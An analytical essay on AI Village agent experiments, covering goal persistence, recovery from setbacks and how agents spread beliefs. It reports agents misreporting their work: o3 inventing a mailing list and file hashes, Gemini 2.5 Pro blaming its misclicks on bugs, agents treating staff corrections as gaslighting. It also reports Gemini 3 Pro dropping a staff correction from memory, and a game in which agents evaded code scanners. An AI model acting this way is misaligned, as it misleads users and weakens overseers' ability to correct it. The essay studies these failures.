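Researchers could use AI Digest's released logs to develop better measures. The most useful might be the share of run hours that an agent spends on actions that could reach a donor. Posting a tweet or answering Minuteandone would count, but updating a tracker or checking the total would not. Building a donation page is preparation, so a researcher could put it in a separate category that counts only if the agent later publishes the page.

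An easy first pass would be to sort the computer sessions by the goals that the agents wrote for them and then check a sample against the screenshots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had five sessions on its last day, and it might have reached a donor in only one, "Share JustGiving URLs". Even that depends on whether it shared the links with the public or with its teammates.

The measure should use hours, because counting actions would exaggerate Claude Opus's fundraising effort by including each of its ClawPrint comments. Those comments are also the hardest to classify, since they promoted the fundraiser to other agents, which rarely have money, although one agent brought in its human. The fairest solution is probably to report the share both with and without promotion to agents.

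Some other quantities would help to separate persistence from mere activity:

- the time between an agent's announcement that it will do something and its doing it;
- the share of its checks on the total that found a new donation;
- the share of its donor-facing work that it began without a prompt from staff or viewers.

The 2026 drive averaged fewer than one donor a day, so an agent that checked the total every hour would almost always have found nothing new. A sensible agent would notice this and check less often.

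These measures would show whether agents kept to the goal, and they would make the two drives much easier to compare than the amounts raised do, since they depend less on the size of the audience. They would not measure the quality of the work. An agent that sent ten thousand emails to strangers would spend nearly all its time on actions that could reach a donor, even though the recipients would be right to complain.

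### Claims of improvement during 2025

AI Digest does claim, based on other weeks, that agents became better at keeping to a goal. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky says that o3 and GPT-5 were notorious for leaving assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks, and that GPT-5.2 had not done this. The evidence against o3 is strong. AI Digest reports that when the goal was to complete as many games as possible in a week, o3 spent the entire week scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet.

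The case for GPT-5.2 is weaker because Tekofsky had less time to observe it. o3 joined in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, but GPT-5.2 had not yet joined by mid-November, so she had watched it for less than three months when she published her review in early February. An agent that abandons its goal once every few months could easily look reliable for that long. Still, GPT-5.2 worked on several goals without the habit that o3 showed repeatedly, which is some evidence of a real change.

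Tekofsky also compares Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by then had been in the Village longer than any other agent. Opus 4.5 played 15 chess tournament matches and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum of the Village's year, compared with 8 of each for 3.7 Sonnet. She describes this as nearly double the pace and credits Opus 4.5's more reliable and effective actions.

That explanation is plausible, but it is more about skill than about keeping to a goal. A model that clicks accurately will play more matches in the same number of hours even if it is no more determined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept trying to play chess. According to AI Digest, it struggled with the site's controls for days and mistook some of its own illegal moves for bugs, then gave up on clicking and sent its moves through an interface meant for programs. It was arguably the more persistent of the two, since it had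 more to overcome.

The counts leave out quality as well. A match counts as one whether it ends in a win or stops after a few moves, and an exhibit counts as one even if visitors can't open it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed several sessions to make one of its exhibits accessible. Counts can also rise enormously without a matching rise in persistence when an agent finds something it can automate. In a competition to publish breaking news, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first put out 12 stories and finished seventh. Then, over two days in February 2026, it published more than 33,800 by running a script over the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices.

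Chess matches and museum exhibits also come in ready-made units, so an agent can always move on to the next one. Fundraising has a few obvious first steps, such as setting up a page and announcing it, but after that the agent has to come up with its own ideas. Tekofsky notes that the agents of late 2025 stayed on task for longer, but that their effectiveness often dropped once they had done the most obvious tasks. The 2026 drive fits this pattern well, since its agents had a donation page and their first donors within two days, and one agent then went on to write 187,270 comments.

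### Waiting and monitoring

The agents of 2026 had fewer of the old distractions, but they still spent time not working on the goal. Kimi K2.6, an open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined in the last days of the drive, posted repeatedly on message boards for agents, and then waited. GPT-5.4 spent time on history searches. GPT-5 was not part of the fundraiser and spent that month in the other chat room, where the agents were playing a role-playing game. For more than eight days, it announced that it was about to complete one step but did not do so. Months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro was opening sessions in order to wait.

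Earlier agents had similar habits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was checking donation totals in April 2025 much as GPT-5.4 checked the chat history a year later, and GPT-4o had already taken waiting to its extreme. The newer forms are harder to spot because the agent keeps referring to its assigned goal. Playing Wordle is plainly a departure from fundraising, but an agent that monitors the fundraiser appears to be on task throughout its log.

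Waiting can also be the right thing to do, but a persistent agent should keep doing what it can in the meantime. In mid-April the agents needed staff approval for most outreach, and a bug lost their first batch of requests. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, gemini-3-1-pro wrote that the team was waiting for those decisions and listed the sites where it was still posting. Kimi could have used the same sites but stopped instead.

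GPT-5.4 spent part of the campaign's final days editing dozens of pages on the campaign site, changing "are raising money" to "raised money" and "live campaign" to "archived campaign". AI Digest's history praises the model's care. But if any of those edits went online before the drive closed on 24 April, visitors who wanted to donate would have read that it was already over.

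## Recovering from setbacks and knowing when to change course

An agent that keeps to its goal will still fail at many of the things it tries. To recover from a failure, it has to do four things:

- notice that something has gone wrong;
- find the cause;
- choose between another attempt and another method;
- go back to the goal.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose command is rejected because it lacks permission. The agent misses the error message and goes on to issue commands that depend on the change the rejected command would have made.

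During a 2025 contest between merchandise stores, Claude Opus 4 noticed that a "Create store" button had failed but couldn't find the cause. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, it spent more than 75 minutes clicking, looking through the browser's console and trying other platforms before a viewer pointed out that the store name it had typed was too long.

An agent can also understand its problem and still make the wrong choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro often posted that it would wait, sometimes hundreds of times in nearly the same words. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* quotes a message in which the agent correctly recognised that it was in a loop: "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait."

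Finally, an agent can get so absorbed in a workaround that it doesn't return to the goal. In AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the agents wanted a phone service to call venues. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still trying to sign up for one after the team had stopped looking for a venue.

### Twenty-six days without a venue

The event began as a writing project. After the 2025 charity drive, the staff let the agents choose their own goal, and they proposed an interactive story. When the staff hinted that this was a little modest, the agents added a suggestion from Twitter and set out to celebrate the story with 100 people in person. The story, which they called *Resonance*, takes place in a futuristic city, and the audience votes on what the hero, Elian, does next.

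The team started with o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Within a week, o4-mini replaced GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 then replaced o4-mini. o3 took charge of finding a venue and began by making up a budget.

AI Village counted eight emails that the agents sent to venues over the next 26 days: one from o3, three from 3.7 Sonnet and four from Opus 4. The agents ran for two hours each weekday, or about 36 hours in total.

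The agents spent more time reading about venues than contacting them. AI Digest's history of the event lists several venues that required a permit or registered charity status. On the first day, o3 found a 280-seat hall in San Francisco that required 30 days' notice. The event took place 33 days later, so the agents could have met that deadline by applying in the first three days.

3.7 Sonnet was already negotiating with one venue by email when it learned that the price started at $7,500. The agents had no money. By then, an invented budget had gone uncorrected for up to ten days, even though o3 had been looking at free venues since the start.

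The agents then turned to free venues, and Opus 4 suggested Oakland's public library. The library had a suitable room but closed at 5:30pm on Saturdays, and the agents wanted to start at 7pm. They emailed anyway, and when nobody answered, Opus 4 decided that somebody would have to phone.

None of the agents could speak or hear. Opus 4 realised this, 3.7 Sonnet emailed the staff to ask them to call, and o3 insisted that it had everything covered. Ten minutes after the email, a viewer offered to make the call, then noticed that the library took bookings online. The agents had changed their method when the library didn't reply, but they hadn't looked for online booking, the easiest alternative. They kept trying to open accounts with Zoom, TextNow, Google Voice and Twilio, in case they had to phone other venues.

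On 10 June, Binksmith told the agents to stop looking for venues, pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come. (AI Village says this was day 20 of the goal, but according to the dated history it was day 26, which also matches the count of emails.) o3 immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

By then the agents had used about three quarters of their run hours. They had switched from paid venues to free ones and from email to the phone, but they had only changed how they tried to book a room, and they don't seem to have considered whether they needed one.

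### Eight days to find guests

Once a park was chosen, 3.7 Sonnet made a sign-up form and started promoting the event on Twitter. The agents made several forms, none of which worked for the public at first, and o3 kept sharing incomplete links. Viewers explained how to paste a URL, and 3.7 Sonnet repaired its form after someone reported it was broken. On the night of the event, o3 still needed more than an hour to paste a link into the chat. The agents also spent days looking for a list of 93 contacts that never existed.

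Two days before the event, the agents believed that nobody had signed up. Opus 4 then opened the form's responses and found that eight people had. The recovery took a single check, which any of the agents could have made earlier.

They also needed a human to read the story aloud. The staff had found somebody to stream the event but told the agents to find the reader themselves. Opus 4 emailed two people from the sign-up list, and both said yes. 3.7 Sonnet asked on Twitter and got an answer sooner, from Larissa Schiavo, who later helped with the 2026 event. Both methods worked, so the search for a reader was probably the agents' best recovery in the project.

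The event still nearly went wrong. Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that 3.7 Sonnet replied within 15 minutes of her offer on 17 June, but her next three emails went unanswered because the agents were offline. She decided to go to the park without hearing from them. The slides reached her at 6:08pm the next day, 52 minutes before the advertised start, along with a QR code that didn't work.

After the audience's first vote, the next part of the story made no sense. Schiavo asked the agents in the chat to find out what was wrong, and they edited the slides while the audience waited. AI Digest credits Opus 4 with the rewrite, while Schiavo says 3.7 Sonnet helped the most. The slides had other dead ends too, which the agents could have found beforehand by following each branch of the story.

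AI Village counted 23 people at the event, against the target of 100. AI Digest's history and Schiavo both put attendance at around 25. Many of them already knew Schiavo, so it is unclear how many came because of the agents' publicity.

The agents then tried to order her a cheese pizza, going from one delivery site to another without a credit card. Meanwhile, a stranger from a nearby running club offered the group his club's leftover cheese pizzas. The agents had nothing to do with his offer, though someone reading an agent's log could easily mistake it for a success after a long struggle.

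### How much of the recovery was the agents' own

The table below combines the three accounts of the event. The durations are approximate, since none of the accounts times every step.

| Setback | Who noticed it | Who supplied the way out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget was invented | The agents, from a venue's quote; viewers also told them | The agents, who turned to free venues | Up to 10 days |
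| The library didn't answer | Opus 4 | A viewer, who suggested booking online | 10 minutes from 3.7 Sonnet's request, but no booking followed |
| There was still no venue | Staff | Staff, who told the agents to use a park | 26 days |
| Sign-up forms and links failed | Viewers | Viewers for the links, 3.7 Sonnet for its form | Dozens of attempts; o3 still had trouble a week later |
| Nobody was there to read the story | Staff | 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 | A few days |
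| Nobody seemed to have signed up | The agents | Opus 4, who checked the form | One check, two days before the event |
| A branch of the story was broken | Schiavo | The agents, who edited the slides | A short wait during the reading |

The agents did much of the practical recovery work, but people noticed four of the seven setbacks. People also supplied at least part of the solution in three cases, including the lack of a venue, which could have prevented the event. Only the recovery from the missing sign-ups was clearly the agents' own from beginning to end. The move to free venues was almost entirely their own, though viewers had also reminded them that they had no money.

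This count probably understates how often the agents recovered from errors, since people are more likely to write about a four-week search than about an error that an agent corrected in ten seconds. Still, it is fairly clear that the agents could often fix a problem once they knew about it, but were much worse at noticing it.

The agents also gave up too soon on some things. Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted with a phone account that nobody needed, but it gave up on sharing illustrations it had made for the story, which could have used them. It tried to send one through the chat as a long string of text, which the chat cut off. It then emailed a picture to all the other agents, who ignored it. Gemini didn't ask why or send the rest, and the staff found them on its computer after the event.

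AI Village suggests that how well an agent judges when to persist depends largely on how well it understands its situation. The phone call to the library fits this explanation. Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet knew that they couldn't call, so they could look for someone else to do it. o3 believed that it had a phone, so it had no reason to look for another method.

### The merchandise contest

For the next goal, each agent got its own merchandise store and competed to make the most profit. The contest lasted 31 run hours between 26 June and 15 July 2025. After the staff closed the chat to viewers, fewer people could tell an agent about problems such as a store name that was too long.

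AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the official results, which Binksmith took from the agents' accounts with Printful, a printing company. The last column comes from the histories of the contest and Gemini's own account.

| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders | Orders the agent thought it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | About 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
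| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |

Opus 4 won even though it had misread its dashboard. o3 and Gemini had apparently not checked their orders for some time. o3 had eight sales by the final session, but it thought it had none and tried to recover by buying something from its own store.

None of the agents noticed during the contest that most of their T-shirts came in only one size, because Printful makes sellers select each size separately. They found out when the chat reopened and a customer complained about having to buy an extra small.

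### Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its own account of the contest, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which describes a series of system failures. The agent writes that Firefox's password manager blocked the sign-up form, that Printful's "Publish" button didn't respond, and that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to continue. Later, it lost access to its files, then to its terminal, browser and email.

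The staff corrected this account, noting that most of the "bugs" were Gemini's own mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place or filling in a field incorrectly. They did confirm one fault, in the part of the scaffold that ran Gemini's terminal. That fault would have made Gemini's other claims of bugs more believable, and Gemini had no easy way to tell real bugs from its own mistakes.

Tekofsky says that Gemini also recorded repeated interface errors in its memory, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a system bug too. An agent that misses a button for the first time may check where it clicked. If its notes already attribute misses to a faulty button, it has an explanation ready and adds each new miss to the notes. She doesn't know whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have developed the same habit, since the Village had only one copy.

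On 9 July, Gemini published an article on the website Telegraph titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* quotes a passage in which Gemini says it is stuck "due to a fundamentally broken environment" and not for lack of strategy or effort. Gemini was trying to reach somebody at AI Digest, but it had already emailed the staff's help address, received an answer and ignored it.

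Gemini's store opened 13 days before the contest ended, so it had been open for about a week when Gemini published its plea. The four orders show that Gemini had listed at least one product, although AI Digest's machine-written history of the contest repeats Gemini's version of events and says it never did.

The staff stepped in the next day. Zak, one of the people running the Village, worked out that Gemini was clicking the wrong things because it was misusing a tool that gives the coordinates of items on the screen. The staff explained this to Gemini and restarted its computer. The help seems to have worked quickly, since Gemini uploaded its T-shirt with about five days to spare, but it is unclear whether the explanation or the restart made the difference.

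The improvement didn't last. A week after the staff's visit, Gemini emailed them about more "critical" problems, including a "Continue" button that wouldn't respond. A viewer found that Gemini had been trying to sell shirts for less than Printful charged to make them. Zak had corrected one mistake about one tool, and Gemini still took an unresponsive button to mean that the website was broken.

### Nudges between agents

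Agents often reported bugs that may have been their own mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was an extreme case. In September 2025, the agents were supposed to hold a debating tournament but stopped to document bugs, although Binksmith repeatedly told them to get on with the debates. They couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported, which AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* takes as support for Binksmith's view that the agents were at fault. This is only rough evidence, because some real bugs are intermittent and an agent can reproduce its own mistake by repeating it.

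At the end of that month, the staff asked the agents to help each other overcome their recurring problems. AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* reports that the agents described their own habits accurately. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro admitted they tended to blame the platform, and xAI's Grok 4 said it kept trying workarounds for too long. Each agent also suggested a "nudge", a short reminder the others could give it when it got stuck.

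Grok 4 tried the Enter key more than 20 times without success. Claude Opus 4.1 told it to stop and click the "Go" button instead, and gave it the coordinates. Grok 4 eventually did so and said it would use the mouse in future, but it fell into similar loops dozens more times that week.

Opus 4.1 also noticed that Gemini had posted the same message 11 times in 17 minutes, saying it was waiting for GPT-5, and asked Gemini what simple thing it could do instead. Gemini stopped at once. By the end of the week, it had gone more than 175 minutes without posting needlessly, which AI Digest's history calls the week's most impressive achievement. The silence meant fewer interruptions for the other agents, but it is weak evidence that Gemini had recovered, because Gemini could have been just as stuck without announcing it.

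The agents also agreed on a "2-action rule": if the same action fails twice with the same result, try something else. The rule is a sensible way to stop an agent from repeating a failed action, such as pressing Enter 20 times, but it doesn't help the agent find the cause of the failure. An agent that blames a website for its own misclicks could follow the rule by moving to another website and misclicking there.

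Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had just joined the Village, spent more than 140 minutes failing to type into a shared document before it tried a new one. Typing worked there, which showed that the fault was in the shared document rather than in Google Docs or its own keyboard. The test takes about a minute, and Sonnet 4.5 could have saved more than two hours by starting with it.

The nudges worked best when they came from another agent at the moment of failure. There is less evidence that the agents learned to do without them. The staff let the agents choose their own goals the following week, and AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that the agents were still struggling with supposed platform bugs, most of which were their own mistakes.

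### The contrast with Gemini 3 Pro

Tekofsky cites two Gemini models as evidence of progress during 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro often expressed despair and gave up, while Gemini 3 Pro, which joined later that year, "persists through setbacks without expressing distress".

But an agent can sound calm and still make a diagnosis at least as bad as blaming the "Publish" button. Tekofsky reports that during a chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to think that a human was operating its computer, and that this person was slowing down and needed coffee.

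Like the older model, Gemini 3 Pro focused on bugs. In December 2025, the two models compiled catalogues of supposed faults, with names like "The Toast Blockade" and "The Dock Trap", according to AI Digest (2025). Binksmith told them on 9 December that most of the problems they were seeing were their own mistakes.

In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe how each agent responded to the news. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it and recorded the event in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation". Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz see this request as a refusal to take Binksmith's word, but it was also a good test and a better response than a confession.

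When the test failed to reproduce the bugs, however, Gemini 3 Pro recorded in its memory that it had debunked them itself, and the memory no longer included Binksmith's message. This did no immediate harm because the conclusion was correct. But the agent had lost the record that its first belief was wrong and the staff had been right, which might have helped it the next time.

Tekofsky's comparison therefore gives better evidence of what the models did than of why they did it. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have kept working where its predecessor would have quit. To find out whether it recovered better, a researcher would need to measure how long each model took to switch from a failed method to one that worked, and how often a person had to help.

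### The "hostile adversary" of 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed in the Village, and by June 2026 it had come to believe that a hostile intelligence was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) counts 58 reports of attacks in a week when Gemini was supposed to be playing text adventures. Gemini wanted to publish a manifesto about the adversary on Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship, but thought the adversary was blocking the software.

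On 22 June, the staff asked all the other agents to help, gave them access to Gemini's computer, and told them to stay true to what they thought was real.

Gemini's belief in an adversary had become very hard for ordinary events to disprove, because it counted a successful web search as evidence and would have counted a failed one too. When a search for firewall tools worked, Gemini took this as a sign that the adversary was filtering by keyword and that it had chosen a keyword specific enough to get through.

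The other agents proposed tests whose results would be harder for Gemini to explain away. Gemini ran one command to fetch a web page and another to simulate installing software. Both worked, and Gemini formally retracted its theory. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* puts the time at nine minutes. AI Digest's history suggests the retraction came more than an hour after the staff's opening message, so the nine minutes may cover only the decisive part of the conversation.

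The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, a better result than the staff had managed in July 2025. Gemini also accepted the Village's goals again, but it was no better at achieving them. AI Village says that Gemini was still mostly misclicking and now blamed bugs instead of the adversary. The other agents had corrected the most damaging part of its belief, but not its original mistake of blaming its misclicks on something else.

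### Why recovery matters more in longer tasks

A simple calculation shows how much the length of a task matters. Suppose that a task needs *n* steps, that each step fails with probability *q*, and that the agent repairs a failure with probability *r*. A step then goes wrong for good with probability *q*(1 − *r*). If the steps are independent and all of them are necessary, the chance of finishing is

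(1 − *q*(1 − *r*))^*n*.

The table uses *q* = 0.02, so that one step in fifty fails. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real agent.

| Chance of repairing a failure (*r*) | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps | Unrepaired failures expected in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

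An agent that repairs half its failures finishes the short task more often than not but almost never finishes the long one. An agent that repairs 90% of its failures has the same chance of finishing 50 steps as an agent that repairs 99% has of finishing 500. If a task becomes ten times longer, the agent has to cut the share of failures it leaves unrepaired to about a tenth to keep the same chance of finishing.

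*n* should be the number of steps the task needs, not the number the agent takes. Wang and colleagues similarly define a task's length as the fewest useful actions that could complete it. If an agent clicks "Publish" four hundred times without success, it has repeatedly failed one short step, which should count only once.

The formula is also too strict for an event like *Resonance*, which went ahead despite a broken QR code, several dead ends in the story and fewer than a quarter of the guests. It better suits a task like setting up a store, because an agent that can't get past the sign-up form can't sell anything.

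### When one failure leads to the next

The formula assumes failures are independent, but a false belief in an agent's memory breaks that assumption. Suppose an agent normally repairs 90% of its failures, which gives it a 37% chance of finishing 500 steps. At step 100, it wrongly notes that the website is broken, stops checking its own clicks, and from then on repairs only half its failures. Its chance of finishing drops to about 1.5%. If somebody corrects the note 50 steps later, the chance is about 25%. These figures, like those in the table, are illustrative, but they show why an early correction helps much more than a late one.

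In Gemini's case, the damage came from one mistake that made it less likely to repair all the later ones. Failures that depend on each other don't always make things worse, though. If they bunch together in a few terrible runs, more of the other runs may finish without any.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) looked for this effect in a much larger set of runs. It tested ten open models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. With the plain scaffold, average success was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52% on tasks that take two hours or more.

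They argue that as tasks get longer, success rates often fall faster than they would if failures were independent, because an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it. For example, the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the short tasks. If a task of 30 minutes to two hours were like four short ones in a row, the model should have succeeded on about 33% of these longer tasks, but it succeeded on only 22%.

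That example isn't typical of the study's results. The same rule gives 34% for the average of all ten models, but they achieved about 50%. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest, should have achieved 74% but achieved 85%. So the study is good evidence that longer tasks are harder, but weak evidence that a wrong hypothesis is the reason. The rule is also crude, because a task that takes a person four times as long may not need four times as many steps from an agent.

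Wang and colleagues examined failures in over 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude. As tasks got longer, mistakes in planning and memory made up a growing share of the failures. A language model classified most of the failures, and its labels agreed well with human ones in a check of 40 runs. Gemini's broken button would fit two of their categories, false assumptions and mistakes that build on earlier mistakes.

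Khanal and colleagues found that notes can hurt an agent's performance even when they contain no false beliefs. Their second scaffold let the agent save notes, which it then saw at every step. On the longer tasks, this made six of the ten models perform worse and improved none. The researchers attribute this to the extra steps and the growing amount of text. Their agents could manage without notes because they had at most 70 steps and could see what they had done so far. An agent in the Village needs notes, because after about 40 actions they may be its only record of its earlier work.

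## How several agents help and hinder one another

An agent's notes also contain much that it picked up from other agents. A teammate can give it a method it was missing, or a false belief that it still acts on a week later.

### Chat, files and hand-offs

The agents affect each other mainly through the group chat. An agent can copy a message it considers important into its memory file, where the message stays after the chat has moved on.

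The agents also share files. In 2025 these were mostly Google Docs and spreadsheets, and an agent had to type its colleagues' email addresses into a dialog box to share one. Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that GPT-5 spent a day and a half of a five-day contest writing a scoresheet and trying to share it. By 2026 the agents kept their projects in a joint account on GitHub, a site for storing code, where they could work on the same files. They can also email each other, but Binksmith says they often don't read the messages.

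Dividing up the work makes one agent depend on another. During a forecasting project, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs that would start as soon as GPT-5 posted the address of a tracking sheet, but GPT-5 never posted it. In its farewell report, quoted by AI Digest, DeepSeek compared the idle programs to "a loaded weapon". In the 2025 chess tournament, DeepSeek couldn't use the website, so Gemini 2.5 Pro made it an account and generated a token (a password for programs). AI Digest reports that the token was invalid. After several more tokens, Binksmith supplied credentials that worked.

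An agent can also keep helping another for a long time if the task is in its notes. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) shows the agent's memory file from 5 November, which includes a daily duty to nudge Opus 3, an agent that did little except pause, and lists the result so far as "zero action".

### The list of 93 contacts

In June 2025, while the agents were preparing the *Resonance* event, o3 announced that it had a mailing list of 93 people, but no such list existed. According to AI Village, o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look the list up. 3.7 Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". An agent that found this file could easily conclude that the list had existed and somebody had lost its contents.

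All four agents recorded the list in their memories and spent four days searching for it. According to AI Digest, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A SHA-256 hash is a string of characters computed from a file's contents, so nobody can compute one without the file. The other agents had no reason to expect a hash from an agent that didn't have the file.

Several people told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept looking for it. The scaffold may explain part of this. A correction in the chat stays in an agent's prompt only while it is recent, but the memory file is included at every step. An agent that stopped looking for the list could also start again when a teammate mentioned it.

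Before giving up, the agents tried to rebuild the list. Claude Opus 4 searched its mailbox and collected the addresses of the other agents and the staff's help desk. 3.7 Sonnet did much the same and added three venues. o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets, which were probably the only entries that could have brought anyone to the park.

By 13 June, the agents seem to have believed that their sign-up form had collected responses and lost them. Binksmith wrote to them that day to say that this was wrong, and that it was in their memories because one agent had hallucinated it and the others had written it down. Unlike a flat denial, his message explained why they had the memory.

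The sources give different dates for the start of the search. According to AI Digest's machine-written history, the agents were discussing the list by 3 June, while AI Village places o3's claim after the choice of Dolores Park on 10 June. The later date fits better because four working days ending with Binksmith's message would start on the 10th.

Tekofsky estimates that the search took more than eight hours of each agent's time, or at least 32 hours for all four. The agents ran for two hours a day, so four days comes to exactly eight hours, and her figure may be the length of the search rather than the time they spent on it. They also did other work that week, including dozens of attempts to share a working sign-up link. But if the search started on the 10th, it lasted for more than half of the 14 hours of running time left before the event.

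Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode, though in her account the search for the missing document lasts one day. The agents took the human correction as gaslighting. In a history later written for the Village, an agent called this a formative moment in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Kozobarich points out that the logs proved only that the agents had searched.

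### When four agents are one witness

When four agents say a document exists because they all read the same message about it, they have only one source between them. Their agreement would be good evidence if each had found the document independently.

Suppose that, before anyone checks, there is a 50% chance that a file is on the shared drive. An agent that checks the drive reports the file 90% of the time when it is there and 10% of the time when it isn't.

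| What happens | Chance that the file exists |
|---|---|
| One agent checks and reports the file | 90% |
| Four agents check separately and all report it | 99.98% |
| One agent checks and three repeat its report | 90% |
| The same, but the first agent reports half of all missing files as present | 64% |

The last row is closest to the case of the 93-person list. The other three agents could only test o3's claim by looking for the file themselves. When they found nothing, they should have become less confident in the claim, but they seem to have taken this as a sign that the file was lost.

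Kozobarich writes that in the Village "consensus has gravity", and she cites two studies that found something similar elsewhere. In one, agents in group discussions heard other agents give persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and later remembered the falsehoods as true. In the other, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them, but they counted their agreement as a second check even though both had relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have faked.

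One possible remedy is a separate arbiter. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. An arbiter agent then decided whether each flaw was real and new. An arbiter should help if it tests the software itself, but one that only read the forum would be relying on the same messages as the other agents.

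### The egg hunt

Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a week in early 2026 when the staff gave 12 agents a reason to distrust each other as they built a role-playing game together. Each day every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur, whose job was to sneak a reference to an egg into the game. The agents could call up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect.

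GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 assigned the letters E and G to the uneven spaces in a script that GPT-5 had written and, as Kozobarich recounts, got the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG. The agents voted unanimously to expel GPT-5, which apologised even though it had never been a saboteur.

If the die had six sides, there was a one-in-six chance that GPT-5 was a saboteur that day before DeepSeek looked at the script. Finding "EGG" in it should hardly have changed that probability, because a random sequence of 14 Es and Gs contains "EGG" about 90% of the time. DeepSeek could have implicated almost anyone this way. Any of the other agents could have discovered this by trying the method on a script of its own, but they all voted with DeepSeek instead.

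One agent's confident denial could also lead the group to abandon a true belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update that it had rolled a 1. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, which were the best evidence any of them had. But Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some of them couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

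Mistakes like these can persist in the agents' notes after the day ends. A technical failure led the agents to vote out the Claude Code copy of Opus 4.5. The next day a staff member told them that the failure had been real, but they let their vote stand. One of them recorded in its memory that the copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues", so an agent that relied on that note later would have believed the opposite of what the staff member had said.

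Agents also copied each other's attitude to the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to be a saboteur, partly because the other agents might vote to exclude it from building the game, and Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. Both agreed to play the role when they got another chance.

The egg hunt also provides some of the better evidence that agents can learn from each other over several days. The team wrote scanners that searched new code for words related to eggs, and updated them whenever a saboteur got a new word through. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only saboteurs to succeed, each on its second try. Opus 4.6 got past the scanners by drawing an egg shape instead of writing a word. Tekofsky says that both had learned from their own failed attempts and from those of other agents. That comes close to strategic persistence, since teammates' failures helped them see which methods to drop. But because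 of the dice, few agents had more than one chance, so two successes can't show how common this kind of learning is.

### Copying in the games contest

Seven agents spent a week in August 2025 trying to complete as many online games as they could. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper and gave up on each. It then followed Opus 4 to 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles with the arrow keys. Even random moves make progress in 2048, which suited agents that often misread the screen. Binksmith gives 3.7 Sonnet's best score as 3,076, compared with 3,036 for Opus 4. AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) also describes the agents as converging on 2048.

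AI Digest later repeated the contest without letting the agents share information, and each agent stuck with the first game it found. Tekofsky concludes that the copiers scored higher than they would have alone, but she doesn't give the scores for the repeat runs or say how many there were. Her conclusion is still plausible, because an agent in the chat can read about alternatives that it would otherwise have to think of itself before switching.

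Tekofsky notes that copying made the contest a worse test, because a good score no longer showed that an agent could choose well for itself. Copying could also spread bad choices. Late in the week, Grok 4 started playing Minesweeper after GPT-5 did, though Binksmith thought GPT-5's moves were about as good as random.

GPT-5 picked Minesweeper a minute into the contest and played no other game all week, although it could see the same messages about 2048 as everyone else. The chat can therefore show a stuck agent an alternative, but the agent still has to recognise that it is stuck.

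### One agent against the whole group

AI Digest has tried giving a Village goal to a single agent. Its published finding is one sentence in Tekofsky's review of 2025, where she writes that in "a few experiments" a lone agent was typically "similarly effective to the whole village". She doesn't name the goals or the models, or explain how the staff judged effectiveness.

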